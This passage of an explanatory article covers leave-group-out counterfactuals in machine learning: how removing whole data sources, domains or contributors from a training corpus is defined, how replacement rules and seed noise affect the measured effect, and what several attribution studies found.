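# Leave-group-out counterfactuals: what whole data sources and domains contribute to a trained model

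## Removing a group of documents instead of one

A leave-group-out counterfactual compares two versions of a machine-learning model. Developers train one version on a full collection of data and the other in the same way on the same collection minus a group of documents, such as everything from one website, every court opinion, or everything in Portuguese. Any difference between the two versions, beyond chance, is the group's contribution. Researchers use the comparison to divide credit among data suppliers, trace unwanted behaviour to its origin, and work out what a model loses when a publisher withdraws its text. Much of the recent work concerns large language models, but the comparison also applies to image generators and much older statistical models.

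A language model learns by predicting text. Its developers assemble a pretraining corpus, a very large body of text mostly from the web, and software splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. The loss on a single token is about 2.3 if the model gave it a probability of one in ten, and about 0.69 if it gave it one in two. Training makes a very large number of small adjustments to the model's parameters (the numbers inside it), each meant to lower the loss.

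Researchers can measure the result by the model's loss on text held back from training, or by its score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a test suite for methods that trace model behaviour to training data, selects text from a web corpus called FineWeb and scores the resulting models on seven benchmarks, including SciQ (science questions) and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions).

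Developers choose the mixture weights and the random seed before a training run starts. Mixture weights are the shares of training tokens that come from each part of the corpus, for instance 70 per cent web pages, 20 per cent code and 10 per cent books. The random seed is a number that fixes the computer's random choices, chiefly the starting values of the parameters and the order of the documents. Two runs with identical data but different seeds produce slightly different models.

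### The definition

A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened if something had been otherwise. Here the thing that changes is the corpus, and nothing else. Write D for the corpus, S for the group, and A for the training procedure, meaning everything that turns a corpus into a model. Write f for the measure, which takes a finished model and returns a number. The leave-group-out effect of S is then

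f(A(D without S)) − f(A(D)).

The experimenter trains a model on D and computes f, then deletes S, trains a second model from scratch by the same procedure, and computes f again. The effect is the second value minus the first. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) uses the name "leave-group-out effect" for this difference. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, subtract in the same order but call the result the "actual effect", to distinguish it from estimates that take less computation.

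The order of subtraction determines the sign of the effect. In an invented example, a model trained on the full corpus has a loss of 2.10 on held-out legal text, and a model trained without court opinions has a loss of 2.25. The effect is +0.15, which means that the group helped, since a higher loss is worse. A rise of 0.15 corresponds to a fall of about 14 per cent in the typical probability on the right token. If f is benchmark accuracy instead, a negative value means that the group helped. For example, if accuracy drops from 61 to 58 per cent without the court opinions, the effect is −3 points. "Helped" always means helped on the chosen f. The same group can lower the loss on legal text and raise it on poetry, so no single number measures what a group is worth to a model.

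Statisticians usually define influence as the effect of *adding* weight to a data point rather than removing the point, as Koh and colleagues note in a footnote, so the same finding has the opposite sign in the older statistical literature.

The choice of f can also rule out some answers in advance. One measure that Koh and colleagues study is self-loss, the loss on the removed examples themselves. For a newspaper, the effect on self-loss is how much worse the model predicts the newspaper's articles when it hasn't trained on them. If training finds the exact minimum of the total loss, this effect can never be negative, so every source either helps on its own text or makes no difference. This is because retraining without the group fits the remaining data at least as well as before. If it also fitted the group better, the total loss would be lower than the original minimum, which is impossible.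 A positive self-loss effect is therefore weak evidence that the source matters for anything else.

Since A includes a random seed, f(A(D)) is random, and the sensible quantity to estimate is the difference between its averages over seeds with and without the group. The difference between a single pair of runs combines the group's effect with run-to-run noise, which would appear even if both runs used identical data.

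When S contains just one training example, the formula gives the leave-one-out effect. The effect of removing a larger group need not equal the sum of its members' leave-one-out effects. If the corpus contains an article twice, word for word, deleting either copy changes almost nothing because the other remains. Both leave-one-out effects are therefore near zero, but deleting both copies may change the model a good deal. Koh and colleagues make the same point about clusters of similar examples, where removing the whole cluster might change the model a lot even if removing any one example would barely change it.

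*TRAK* (2023), which introduces a method for attributing a model's behaviour to its training data, observes that the vast majority of such methods score a group by summing its examples' scores. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* traces this additivity, in the case of influence functions, to the mathematical approximation they use to estimate removal effects without retraining. It notes that the exact effect of removing a group and retraining is not additive.

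"Counterfactual" also has a limited meaning here. *GUDA* (2026), a study of image generators that groups data by features such as artistic style, states that the word refers to a comparison between models trained with and without a group, not to cause and effect in a fuller model of how the data and outputs came about. Deleting a newspaper from a corpus doesn't remove its influence on the remaining documents, because other writers have still read it, quoted it and argued with it.

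### Sources, domains and contributors

S can be any set of documents, even a random one, but a few kinds of group come up often because people make decisions about them. A source is a group of documents with the same origin, such as all pages from one newspaper's website. A domain (here, not a web domain) is a group of documents of the same kind, such as all legal text, whether it comes from a court's website, a law firm's blog or a scanned book. A contributor is a source made up of one person's or organisation's work, such as the sentences one crowdworker wrote for a training set.

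One document can belong to several of these groups. A newspaper's report on a trial belongs to that newspaper's source group, to the domain "news" or perhaps "law", and to the contributor group of the reporter who wrote it. The effects of those groups therefore overlap, and adding them up would count the report more than once. *GUDA* avoids this by starting from a partition, which divides the data into groups that share no documents.

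A group's size does not determine its effect either. Koh and colleagues estimated the influence of groups of training examples in two small language tasks. In one, where automatic rules had labelled the training data, a rule's influence correlated with the number of examples it labelled, not with its average accuracy. In the other, where crowdworkers had written the examples, a worker's influence had no correlation with the number they contributed. The second result casts doubt on paying contributors by volume, but it comes from a simple classifier and one dataset, so by itself it is limited evidence about web-scale corpora.

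### Resemblance and membership

People often confuse the effect of removing documents with their resemblance to a given output. Suppose a model states the year a bridge opened. A search engine will find pages that give the same year, which are useful for checking the claim. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) calls this corroborative attribution. It compares content with content, so the supporting documents need not come from the training data, and they would equally support the same sentence from a different model. Contributive attribution considers only training sources and how they affected this particular model. One version checks whether the sentence about the bridge would change if a given source had been absent from training.

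How closely a text matches the output can differ from how much removing it changes the output. The page that matches best may have no removal effect, because a hundred other pages also give the year. Removing a body of text that never mentions the bridge may change the output if the model learned from it how to read dates off a table.

Part of the confusion between resemblance and removal effects comes from the tests. Jiao and colleagues compare attribution methods with "non-attribution" baselines such as BM25, a standard formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query. They report that these simple baselines match or beat the attribution methods in some applications. They also found that earlier tests of factual attribution favoured word overlap, so they paraphrased examples to break it. These results don't show that resemblance measures removal effects, because much of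 the suite tests retrieval. Finding a toxic example or the passage that states a fact can be done from the text alone, without knowing how the model was trained.

Whether a document was in the training set is a separate question from how much removing it would change the model. A publisher who suspects that a developer used its articles wants an answer to the first question. One way to get evidence is to plant a marker in the text beforehand and look for it in the model's output later. *Large Language Model Sourcing* (Pang, Gu et al., 2025), a survey of methods for tracing outputs to their origins, describes such markers as explicit and verifiable, but they require changing the data or the training process in advance. Methods that work backwards from a finished model require no such preparation, but their answers are less certain. Even if a document was certainly in the training set, removing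 it may have no effect if near-copies remain.

### Deletion in regression, and after

The practice of deleting data and refitting is decades older than language models. It comes from regression diagnostics, the part of statistics that looks for data points with undue weight in a fitted line. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, proposed deleting one data point, computing the estimates again, and measuring how far they had moved relative to their statistical uncertainty. Statisticians now call the measure Cook's distance. It would seem to require a fresh regression for every point, but Cook showed that the full fit already contains everything needed:

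distance = (t² / p) × (variance of the prediction / variance of the residual).

Here p is the number of parameters, and t is the point's residual, its gap from the fitted line, measured in standard errors. The ratio of variances is large when the point lies in an unusual position and so pulls strongly on the line. A point one standard error off the line with a ratio of nine has the same influence as a point three standard errors off with a ratio of one.

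Cook's first example, which used American employment figures for the sixteen years from 1947 to 1962, showed that a data point can fit badly without having much effect on the estimates. Deleting 1956, the year that fitted worst, changed the estimates far less than deleting 1951, which moved them to the edge of a 35 per cent confidence region around their original values. Cook remarks that 1951 was the first full year of the Korean conflict.

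Statisticians soon went from studying the influence of one point to studying that of several. *Characterizations of an Empirical Influence Function for Detecting Influential Cases in Regression* (Cook and Weisberg, 1980) discusses ways to assess the influence of individual cases or groups of cases, with data from a cloud-seeding experiment as the example. Cook and Weisberg followed the paper with a book, *Residuals and Influence in Regression* (1982).

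Machine-learning researchers adopted the idea but could not use the same formula for neural networks. Linear regression has one best answer for each dataset, and algebra gives the answer for the reduced dataset with little extra computation. A neural network has neither advantage, so finding the exact effect requires another training run. Koh and colleagues, who applied the group version to modern datasets, used logistic regression, a simple classifier that is quick to retrain. For each of five datasets, they built 1,700 groups, ranging from 0.25 to 25 per cent of the training examples, and compared the estimated effects with the actual ones. They left a sixth dataset of about 393,000 examples out of this comparison because repeated retraining would have taken too much computation. For language models, Jiao and colleagues describe leave-one-out evaluation as computationally prohibitive and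 note that even an approximate version takes hundreds of retrainings.

### What "remove this newspaper" means

The formula assumes that S is already defined. It is clear what deleting the row for 1951 means in a regression with sixteen rows, but deciding which documents belong in S is often the hardest part of the problem with a web corpus.

Suppose a developer wants to know what a model gained from one newspaper. The easiest group to delete is every document whose web address belongs to the newspaper. A simple filter can do this in one pass, but it leaves behind every copy of the newspaper's articles on other sites, including syndicated versions, archives and long quotations in forums. To remove those too, the developer has to search for matching text and decide how close a match counts, and whether to delete all of a blog post that quotes three paragraphs or only those paragraphs. A still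 wider group includes every document containing the facts that the newspaper reported. If it uncovered a bribery scandal, that group contains rival newspapers' follow-up stories, the encyclopaedia entry and the court filings. The newspaper wrote hardly any of these documents, and no text-matching program will find them all.

Let f be the model's accuracy on questions about the scandal. Deleting the web address may leave accuracy unchanged, because the rivals covered the story too. Deleting the facts could reduce accuracy to the level of guessing. Both results are correct for their own S, but calling either one "the effect of the newspaper" omits which S was deleted, which determines the answer. The choice of S depends on the decision at hand. A publisher that blocks crawlers from its site controls roughly the first group, and a dispute over copied articles concerns the second. The third is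 closest to what editors mean when they say that a model depends on their journalism. However, even a perfect deletion of that group would not establish their claim, because it also removes whatever the rival papers' reporters would have found out on their own.

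## What replaces the removed data, and when it is removed

Developers usually fix the length of a training run in advance, as a number of tokens. If they remove a group that supplied a fifth of those tokens, they have to either stop a fifth earlier or train on something else instead. The replacement rule is the choice of what, if anything, fills the removed group's share of the training budget. In the formula f(A(D without S)) − f(A(D)), this rule is part of A. If A is one pass over the corpus, the run gets shorter, but if A is training on 100 billion tokens, other text has to fill the gap. "Train without S" doesn't describe a definite experiment until the experimenter states the replacement rule.

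### Three rules for one mixture

Suppose a developer trains a model on 100 billion tokens, of which 70 per cent are web pages, 20 per cent books and 10 per cent code. To measure the effect of the books, the developer can remove them and train on the remaining 80 billion tokens. The developer can also keep the budget at 100 billion tokens and replace the books, either by scaling up web pages and code in their original 7:1 ratio or by giving all 20 billion tokens to one group, such as web pages.

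| Run | Total (billion tokens) | Web | Books | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full corpus | 100 | 70 (70%) | 20 (20%) | 10 (10%) |
| Shrink the run | 80 | 70 (87.5%) | 0 | 10 (12.5%) |
| Scale up the rest | 100 | 87.5 (87.5%) | 0 | 12.5 (12.5%) |
| Give the budget to the web | 100 | 90 (90%) | 0 | 10 (10%) |

Shrinking the run shows what the books added on top of the other text. That is the right comparison for a developer who would lose the books with nothing to replace them, but it combines two changes, because the model also trains for less time. Scaling up the rest keeps the amount of training constant and compares the books with an equal amount of the remaining mixture. Giving the books' budget to the web compares books with web pages, token for token, and leaves the amount of code unchanged. Shrinking and scaling up produce the same mixture weights, so a reader who knows only the weights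 can't tell the two experiments apart.

Suppose the full run ends with a loss of 2.10, the shrunken run with 2.16, the scaled-up run with 2.12 and the run with extra web pages with 2.11 (invented figures). The effect of removing the books is then +0.06, +0.02 or +0.01, depending on the run. The shrunken and scaled-up runs differ only by 20 billion tokens of web text and code, so 0.04 of the 0.06 comes from the shorter training, not from the books in particular. The choice of replacement can even reverse the sign. If f is the loss on legal text and the developer replaces the books with court opinions, the loss will probably fall, even if the books were helping too.

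Keeping the token budget fixed is simple only when the other groups have enough unused text. Removing a group with weight w multiplies the tokens from every other group by 1/(1 − w). Without the books, the factor is 1.25, and code rises from 10 to 12.5 billion tokens. Without the web pages, it is 3.33, and code rises to 33.3 billion. If the developer has only 15 billion tokens of distinct code, the model has to read each file more than twice on average. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026), which measures how much exact repeats harm a model, argues that frontier training has already exhausted the high-quality public text, so developers have to repeat data. A model trained on the scaled-up data may therefore do badly because of repeated code, and the experimenter could mistake that for the effect of removing the web pages.

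### Why some experimenters fix the number of steps

Isonuma and Titov (2024), in *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models*, needed the true effect of removing each of eight datasets to check an unlearning-based estimate that takes less compute. Under the definition they took from Koh and colleagues, the comparison model is trained on all the remaining examples, so its training run is shorter. They object that this overemphasises large datasets, because removing a large one also removes much of the training. They argue that people who ask about a dataset's influence usually want to know whether its type of data matters. They therefore trained every comparison model for the same number of steps, where a step is one adjustment of the parameters after a small batch of examples.

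Their appendix compares the two definitions using a 125-million-parameter language model's loss on ToxiGen, a collection of machine-generated toxic statements about minority groups. The training corpus had 320,000 examples. The largest dataset, web text called Pile-CC, contributed 96,000, and the smallest datasets, which included Wikipedia, contributed 16,000 each. Larger datasets had larger measured effects when the comparison models trained on all the remaining examples, and fixing the number of training steps removed this overestimate.

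The result is unsurprising given how much training each model loses. The full run took 40,000 steps of eight examples each. One pass over the corpus takes 28,000 steps without Pile-CC and 38,000 without Wikipedia. Under the older definition, removing Pile-CC therefore shortens training by 30 per cent and removing Wikipedia shortens it by 5 per cent, regardless of what the two datasets contain.

Whether the older definition "overstates" a source's contribution depends on the question. Isonuma and Titov defend their definition because developers choose datasets under a fixed computing budget. But if a large source disappears and nothing can replace it, the developer will get the shorter run, and the older definition correctly measures the effect of losing the source. Fixing the number of steps also leaves some effects of source size in place. If the extra steps draw only on the remaining examples,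 the model without Pile-CC sees each of them 1.43 times on average, and the model without Wikipedia 1.05 times.

Running both kinds of comparison on the same data helps to separate content from quantity. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, did this with mixtures of English web text and code, training five models with different seeds for each mixture. In their "competitive" setting, the total stays at 132 billion tokens, so more code means less English. In their "additive" setting, the English stays at 132 billion tokens and the code comes on top, up to an equal amount. Removing the code from a competitive mixture means giving its budget to English, while removing it from an additive mixture means shrinking the run. (With only two groups, scaling up the rest and naming a replacement are the same thing.)

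On multiple-choice arithmetic, accuracy in the competitive setting peaked at 40 to 50 per cent code and then tended to fall. In the additive setting, it rose modestly, but those mixtures stopped at 50 per cent code, so the results don't conflict. The later fall may come from a shortage of English, because a competitive mixture with 90 per cent code has only 13.2 billion tokens of it. After the models were trained further to turn active sentences into passive ones, their accuracy on new combinations of words and structures fell as the share of code rose. A shortage of English can't explain this result, because it also appeared in the additive setting, where every model was trained on the same amount of English.

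When an experiment doesn't control the amount of training, a group can appear useful only because including it meant training on more tokens. Petty and colleagues raise this objection to a comparison by Ma and others, who concluded that code improves several kinds of reasoning. The model with code had trained on roughly 42 billion tokens, and the models without it on roughly 26.5 billion. Petty and colleagues make the same objection to an experiment by Longpre and others in which removing code harmed question answering.

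### Removing the same amount at random

An experimenter who shortens the training run can still check whether the amount of text explains the result by training another model on the full corpus with the same amount of text removed at random. If this model does as well as the one trained on the full corpus, the shorter training can't account for the group's effect.

Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) used such a control in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*. They took a model trained on English and trained it further on about 60.5 billion tokens of Persian. They had a list of 500 facts, such as the place where Albert Einstein died, and deleted every Persian sentence that mentioned the subject of any of these facts (in this example, Einstein). This removed 8.50 per cent of the Persian tokens. They then tested the model in Persian by having it choose between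 the true answer and four similar wrong ones.

| Persian training text | Tokens removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full corpus | none | 46.6% |
| Without sentences naming the subjects | 8.50% | 32.4% |
| Without random other sentences | 7.79% | 47.2% |

Accuracy after the random deletion was not significantly different from accuracy with the full corpus, which is good evidence that the 14.2-point fall came from the content of the targeted sentences. However, the control was not completely random. Oji and colleagues kept every sentence that contained a subject or an answer, so it tests the loss of unrelated text. A fully random deletion would also have removed about 8 per cent of the sentences about Einstein, and comparing it with the targeted deletion would show whether the targeted sentences matter more than average ones.

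They also tried replacing the deleted sentences with neutral ones that contained the subject's name but not the facts. Accuracy fell further, to 28.0 per cent, close to the 26.0 per cent that the original English model scored with no Persian training. They suggest that the neutral sentences may have weakened what the model had learned about the subjects in English, or that the duplicated text itself did harm. Either way, text that contains no relevant information can still change the result, so it isn't automatically a safe replacement.

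### Necessary, sufficient or merely helpful

Removing a group S from the full corpus D tests whether S is necessary, training on S alone tests whether it is sufficient, and adding S to a base corpus B tests whether it improves on B. The effect of adding S is f(A(B with S)) − f(A(B)). If B is D without S, and the training run is shorter without S, adding S has the same effect as removing it, with the sign reversed. With a smaller base, the two effects can differ widely. Adding an encyclopaedia to a corpus of novels may teach a model thousands of facts, while a model trained on a web corpus without that encyclopaedia may still learn nearly all of them, because other pages contain them too.

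*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) has results for both removal and training alone. The researchers insert a pattern that represents a concept, such as bread, into a model's internal activations and ask the model whether it detects an injected thought. The score is the percentage of trials with an injection in which the model reports an injected thought, minus the percentage of trials without an injection in which it reports one.

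One of the models is OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers have published checkpoints (saved copies) from several stages of its training. It scored −11.5 before preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of responses to favour one over the other. After the researchers trained it this way on data from eight domains, it scored 14.4 ± 1.6. They then repeated the preference training leaving out one domain at a time, and on each domain alone.

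| Domain of the preference data | Score without it | Score with it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 11.5 ± 2.3 | 3.8 ± 2.7 |
| Language-processing tasks | 11.1 ± 2.3 | 6.5 ± 2.5 |
| Instruction following | 11.6 ± 2.2 | 10.5 ± 2.3 |
| General | 13.1 ± 2.2 | 11.9 ± 2.3 |
| Code | 14.2 ± 2.3 | 8.3 ± 2.2 |
| Mathematics | 12.7 ± 2.2 | 7.8 ± 2.4 |
| Science | 11.9 ± 2.3 | 8.7 ± 2.3 |
| Multilingual | 8.3 ± 2.3 | 14.9 ± 1.8 |

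The paper's caption for these results reads "No single domain is necessary or sufficient", but according to the main text, every domain is sufficient and none is necessary. "Sufficient" has no clear meaning without a threshold. If any score above zero is enough, all eight domains are sufficient, though safety barely qualifies. If a domain has to match the full mixture, most are not sufficient, but multilingual data is, because it scored 14.9 alone and all eight domains together scored 14.4. The caption is therefore wrong about multilingual data under either definition.

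The claim that no domain is necessary is true if it means necessary for scoring above zero, since the lowest score after a removal is 8.3. That score came from removing multilingual data. It is a drop of 6.1 points, about 2.2 times the combined error if the ± figures are independent standard errors. Chance may have exaggerated this drop, since it is the largest of eight, but the model may well need multilingual data to reach its full score.

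The replacement rule determines how surprising the multilingual result is. The study uses 5,000 preference pairs by default, but the appendix on the domain runs doesn't list their sizes. If the multilingual run also used 5,000 pairs, more multilingual data replaced everything that was removed. If it used only the multilingual pairs from the original sample, a fraction of the data did as well as all of it, which would be much more surprising.

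The result also depends on the choice of f. After training on mathematics alone, the model scored 7.8 for detection, but it both detected the injection and named the right concept in only 1.6 per cent of trials, about the same as the 1.7 per cent before preference training. Training on mathematics may be enough for the model to notice an injection but not to identify the concept.

### Removal from the start or partway through

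The definition in the previous section deletes S before the first step of training. Continuing without the group from a checkpoint partway through a run takes much less compute, but it measures only the effect of the group's remaining data. If a developer drops the books for the last fifth of the 100-billion-token run, the model has already trained on 16 billion tokens of books, and the comparison concerns only the other 4 billion. This is the right comparison for a developer whose supplier withdraws during training. It also suits questions about the cooldown, the last phase of pretraining, in which developers lower the learning rate (the size of each adjustment), and researchers have made such a comparison for data whose publishers opted out of crawling. It can't show what the model would be like if it had never trained on books. The Persian experiment has the same limit, since its models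 had already trained on English text about Einstein.

In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) describe how to replay one segment of training with altered data. First, they select test items that show the behaviour of interest at a particular checkpoint, such as questions that the model has just begun to answer correctly. Next, they search the segment of data before that checkpoint for documents that match those items. Finally, they change the matching documents and train on the segment again, starting from the checkpoint before it. They also restore the optimizer state, the running record of recent adjustments used to set the next one, and keep the learning rate and the order of the unchanged documents the same.

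Their first case study tested OLMo 2 models with one billion and seven billion parameters on facts such as the capital of France. They replaced every document in the segment that mentioned both the subject and the answer (France and Paris) with an unrelated document from the next segment. This kept the run at its original length and changed between 0.5 and 4.7 per cent of the documents. Accuracy on the selected facts fell, but it remained 31 to 67 points above a baseline that always gives the most common answer for that type of fact. When they replaced every document that mentioned either term, the models didn't learn the facts at all, but this changed between 17 and 44 per cent of the documents. Accuracy on the other facts, which served as a control, hardly changed. When they moved documents that mentioned both terms into an earlier segment, the models learned more of the facts early.

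The same method works with edits smaller than a whole document. To study gender bias, Nadkarni and colleagues found documents that mentioned a stereotyped profession and changed only the gender of the pronouns. This narrowed the gap between the models' accuracy on sentences that fit the stereotype and on sentences that go against it. In a third study, on multiple-choice questions, they used search methods to choose which documents to replace. On SciQ, replacing the documents that BM25 ranked highest reduced the smaller model's accuracy on the selected questions from 89.8 to 48.3 per cent, while replacing those chosen by a search method based on learned representations of meaning reduced it to 59.4. The difference comes partly from how well each method finds the relevant documents, so even the larger fall may underestimate what the relevant documents contributed.

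Replaying a segment from the same checkpoint, on the same data in the same order, gave different results, and fixing the seed doesn't remove this noise. Nadkarni and colleagues attribute it to splitting the work across many processors. Because of the noise, they ran each condition three or five times and reported averages.

The replayed segments were short, 500 steps for the smaller model and 150 for the larger one, and all came early in pretraining. The models had already seen all the data before each segment, which may be why removing the matching documents only partly prevented learning. The models were tested at the end of the altered segment, so the results show whether those documents helped a model learn a fact by that point. A model that hasn't learned the capital of France by step 2,000 may still learn it from later documents.

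## Why a source's effect is easier to measure than a document's

The argument for studying groups instead of single documents has three premises. Removing one document usually changes a model much less than changing the random seed does. Removing a large group can change it more than changing the seed does. Developers, publishers and regulators mostly make decisions about sources, not documents. If all three are true, a group's effect is easier to measure and more useful to know than a single document's. The claim that a group's effect is also better defined is weaker.

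### How many runs an effect takes

Suppose that scores from repeated runs on the same data have a standard deviation of σ, and that the true effect of a removal is δ. The usual formula for comparing two averages gives the number of runs needed in each arm, that is, with the group and without it:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ².

The 1.96 corresponds to 5 per cent significance, so a test gives a false alarm one time in twenty when there is no effect. The 0.84 corresponds to 80 per cent power, so the test detects a real effect four times in five. The figures below are illustrative and assume noise of 0.5 benchmark points per run.

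| True effect (points) | Runs per arm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 |
| 0.1 | about 390 |
| 0.01 | about 39,000 |

Four runs per arm is slightly too low, because the experimenter has to estimate the noise from the same few runs, which raises the number to five or six. An effect of 0.01 points is also a high estimate for one document. If a model scores 60 points after training on 100 million documents, the average document's share is 0.0000006 points, and detecting that would take about ten trillion runs per arm.

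Measured noise can be well below or above 0.5 points. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports standard deviations between 0.03 and 0.56 points across three training seeds, for models with 1.34 and 3.33 billion parameters. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained models on 25 versions of web corpora and found standard deviations of up to 2 points at one billion parameters. With a standard deviation of 2 points, detecting a 1-point effect takes 63 runs per arm.

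Loss is often a steadier measure than accuracy. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the loss of a 300-million-parameter model had a standard deviation of about 0.008 across five runs, so detecting a change of 0.01 would take 11 runs per arm. Varying only the initial parameters or only the data order produced nearly as much noise as varying both, so matching the two arms on just one of these removes little noise. Matching them on both can help more. If the scores of matched runs have a correlation of ρ, the formula's n is multiplied by 1 − ρ.

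### One document against the noise

*A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (Nguyen, Seo and Oh, 2023) measured the effects of single examples by training small image classifiers with and without each training image, using ten runs for each condition and the last five checkpoints of each run. For every pair of a training image and a test image, the paper reports a p-value, the probability of seeing such a large change in loss if the training image had no effect. When the initial parameters varied, the p-values averaged 0.331 for a training set of 150 handwritten digits and 0.692 for one of 500 small photographs, the latter no lower than chance would produce.

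When the initial parameters were fixed and only the data order varied, the average p-value for the digits fell to 0.025. Some pairs also showed a consistent influence in most of the experiments, despite the noise. Nguyen and colleagues recommend trusting attribution scores only for such pairs. These were rare, even though each image was one of only 150 or 500, a far larger share than any document has in a web corpus. The problem was worse with larger models. For a vision transformer, a more complex type of image model, the average p-value on the digits rose to 0.786, even with the initial parameters fixed.

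Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, ran a similar experiment on GPT2-small, a language model with 124 million parameters. LoRIF scores training examples by comparing compressed versions of their gradients, and the experiment tested whether these scores match the real effects of removing examples. The training set was 1,024 Wikipedia passages. Before computing any scores, they chose 50 passages at random to remove one at a time. For each of 50 seeds, they trained one model on the full set and 50 models that each lacked a different one of the chosen passages, which made 2,550 runs. Within a seed, all the runs shared the same initial parameters and the same batches, apart from the missing passage.

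They then averaged the effects over the seeds and ranked the 50 removals by their effect on each of 487 test passages. LoRIF's ranking had an average correlation of 0.397 with the measured one, against 0.365 for an earlier method called LoGRA. The resampling intervals for the two averages don't overlap. LoRIF's correlation is still moderate, which could reflect either imperfect scores or noise that remains after 50 seeds. The experiment was feasible only because the training set was tiny. All 2,550 runs took about as many training steps as 11 runs on the full collection of 232,585 passages. In the full collection, each passage would also make up a 227 times smaller share of the data.

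### Effects on the distribution of models

An effect can be meaningful even when noise makes it hard to see. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) argues that leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy". It treats each training run as one draw from a distribution of possible models, and defines a document's influence as the difference between the distributions of f with and without that document.

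Several statistics can measure that difference. The difference in means is, apart from its sign, the leave-one-out effect averaged over seeds. The difference in variance shows whether the document makes results more or less repeatable. The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, so it also reflects changes in shape.

The choice of measure matters for groups as well as for single documents. Mlodozeniec and colleagues removed random subsets from a dataset of concrete strength and ranked the subsets by influence. The top tenth by mean shared 47 per cent of its members with the top tenth by Wasserstein distance, but only 8 per cent with the top tenth by variance. In a simpler artificial task, removing one data point barely changed the average prediction but made predictions vary much more between runs, an effect that comparing only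 averages would have missed.

They also tested their claim about single examples, using a network with about 34,000 parameters trained for 580 steps on the concrete data. They compared predicted removal effects with the results of retraining. The correlation was close to zero for individual runs but approached 90 per cent when they averaged over hundreds of seeds. The single-example effects were real, but even in a network this small, measuring them took hundreds of runs.

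*MAGIC* (2025) proposes "single-model data attribution", which fixes every random choice in training so that the model changes only when the data change. One document's effect on one particular model then has a definite value, without averaging over training runs. This suits someone who wants to know why a deployed model produced a certain sentence. It is less useful to a developer choosing data for the next model, because the next training run will involve different random choices and the document's effect may differ.

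Both approaches weaken the claim that a group's effect is better defined than a single document's. The two effects have the same definition, and it is usually clearer what to delete for a single document. The advantage of groups is that a few training runs can detect their effect.

### Removing large groups

Li and colleagues also removed groups from the full collection of 232,585 passages. For each of ten test passages, they deleted either the training passages with the highest LoRIF scores or those with the lowest, and retrained GPT2-small with three seeds. They measured perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.

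| Passages removed | Change after removing the highest-scoring | Change after removing the lowest-scoring |
|---|---|---|
| 128 (0.06%) | +0.87 | −0.07 |
| 2,325 (1%) | +2.87 | −0.68 |
| 23,258 (10%) | +7.87 | −2.65 |
| 58,146 (25%) | +13.11 | −4.25 |

Larger removals also shortened the training run, but both removals in a row shortened it equally, so this can't explain the gap between the two columns. Groups chosen by LoGRA gave similar results. Removing the highest-scoring passages showed a clear difference between the methods only at 25 per cent.

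These conditions make a group effect easier to detect, because the scores picked out the passages most relevant to each test passage. A newspaper or forum of the same size would contain passages with opposite effects, which could partly cancel. The results support the premise that groups can have large effects, but they don't show that an ordinary source of 128 passages would have a detectable one. Many sources are small, and the effect of a local newspaper that supplies 5,000 of 100 million documents may be as hard to detect on a general benchmark as that of a single page.

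A model that has lost a quarter of its data may be so unlike the original that comparing the two reveals little about smaller changes. In the table, the 128 highest-scoring passages account for about 0.007 points of perplexity each, and the 58,146 highest-scoring for about 0.0002 each. Much of that drop in effect per passage is expected, since the strongest passages come first in the ranking. Still, dividing a source's total effect by its number of documents doesn't give a good estimate of what one more document would contribute. Removing the whole source is the right experiment for deciding whether to keep it, but removing a random half is better if a developer is considering a smaller licence.

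Many published removal experiments also miss the advantage that groups offer by training only one model per arm. With noise of 0.5 points, one pair of runs detects a true 1-point effect only 29 per cent of the time. It gets the sign wrong about one time in twelve, and for a half-point effect about one time in four. Such sign changes occur in practice. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compares three-billion-parameter models with and without an initial phase of training on artificial data. On BLiMP, a grammar test, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points across three seeds.

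The error bars usually reported with benchmark scores reflect the choice of test questions, not the variation between training runs. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task), the sampling error on a 1,000-question test was ±3.4 points. Variation between training runs was roughly twice as large, and earlier comparisons in that project had not accounted for it.

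The direct way to reduce noise between runs is to train with more seeds. Magnusson and colleagues trained three full runs for each corpus at one billion parameters, including versions of one corpus without code or without Reddit. If the noise is 0.5 points, a comparison with three runs per arm can reliably detect effects of about 1.1 points.

In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) offer a partial substitute for repeated runs when researchers can do only one. They trained 20 one-billion-parameter models, ten with different initial parameters and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks that varied a lot between runs also varied a lot between the last few checkpoints of a single run, with R² values of 0.82 and 0.86. A researcher can therefore spot an unreliable benchmark from one run, but averaging that run's checkpoints doesn't remove the effect of its seed.

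Even with enough seeds, a corpus may have too few sources to properly test a method that estimates their effects using less compute. With eight sources, as in Isonuma and Titov's study, the correlation between estimated and measured effects has to exceed about 0.71 to be statistically significant, so a moderately good method could look no better than chance. Koh and colleagues avoided this problem by building many artificial groups, but these may not behave like a real publisher's archive.

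### Who decides about what

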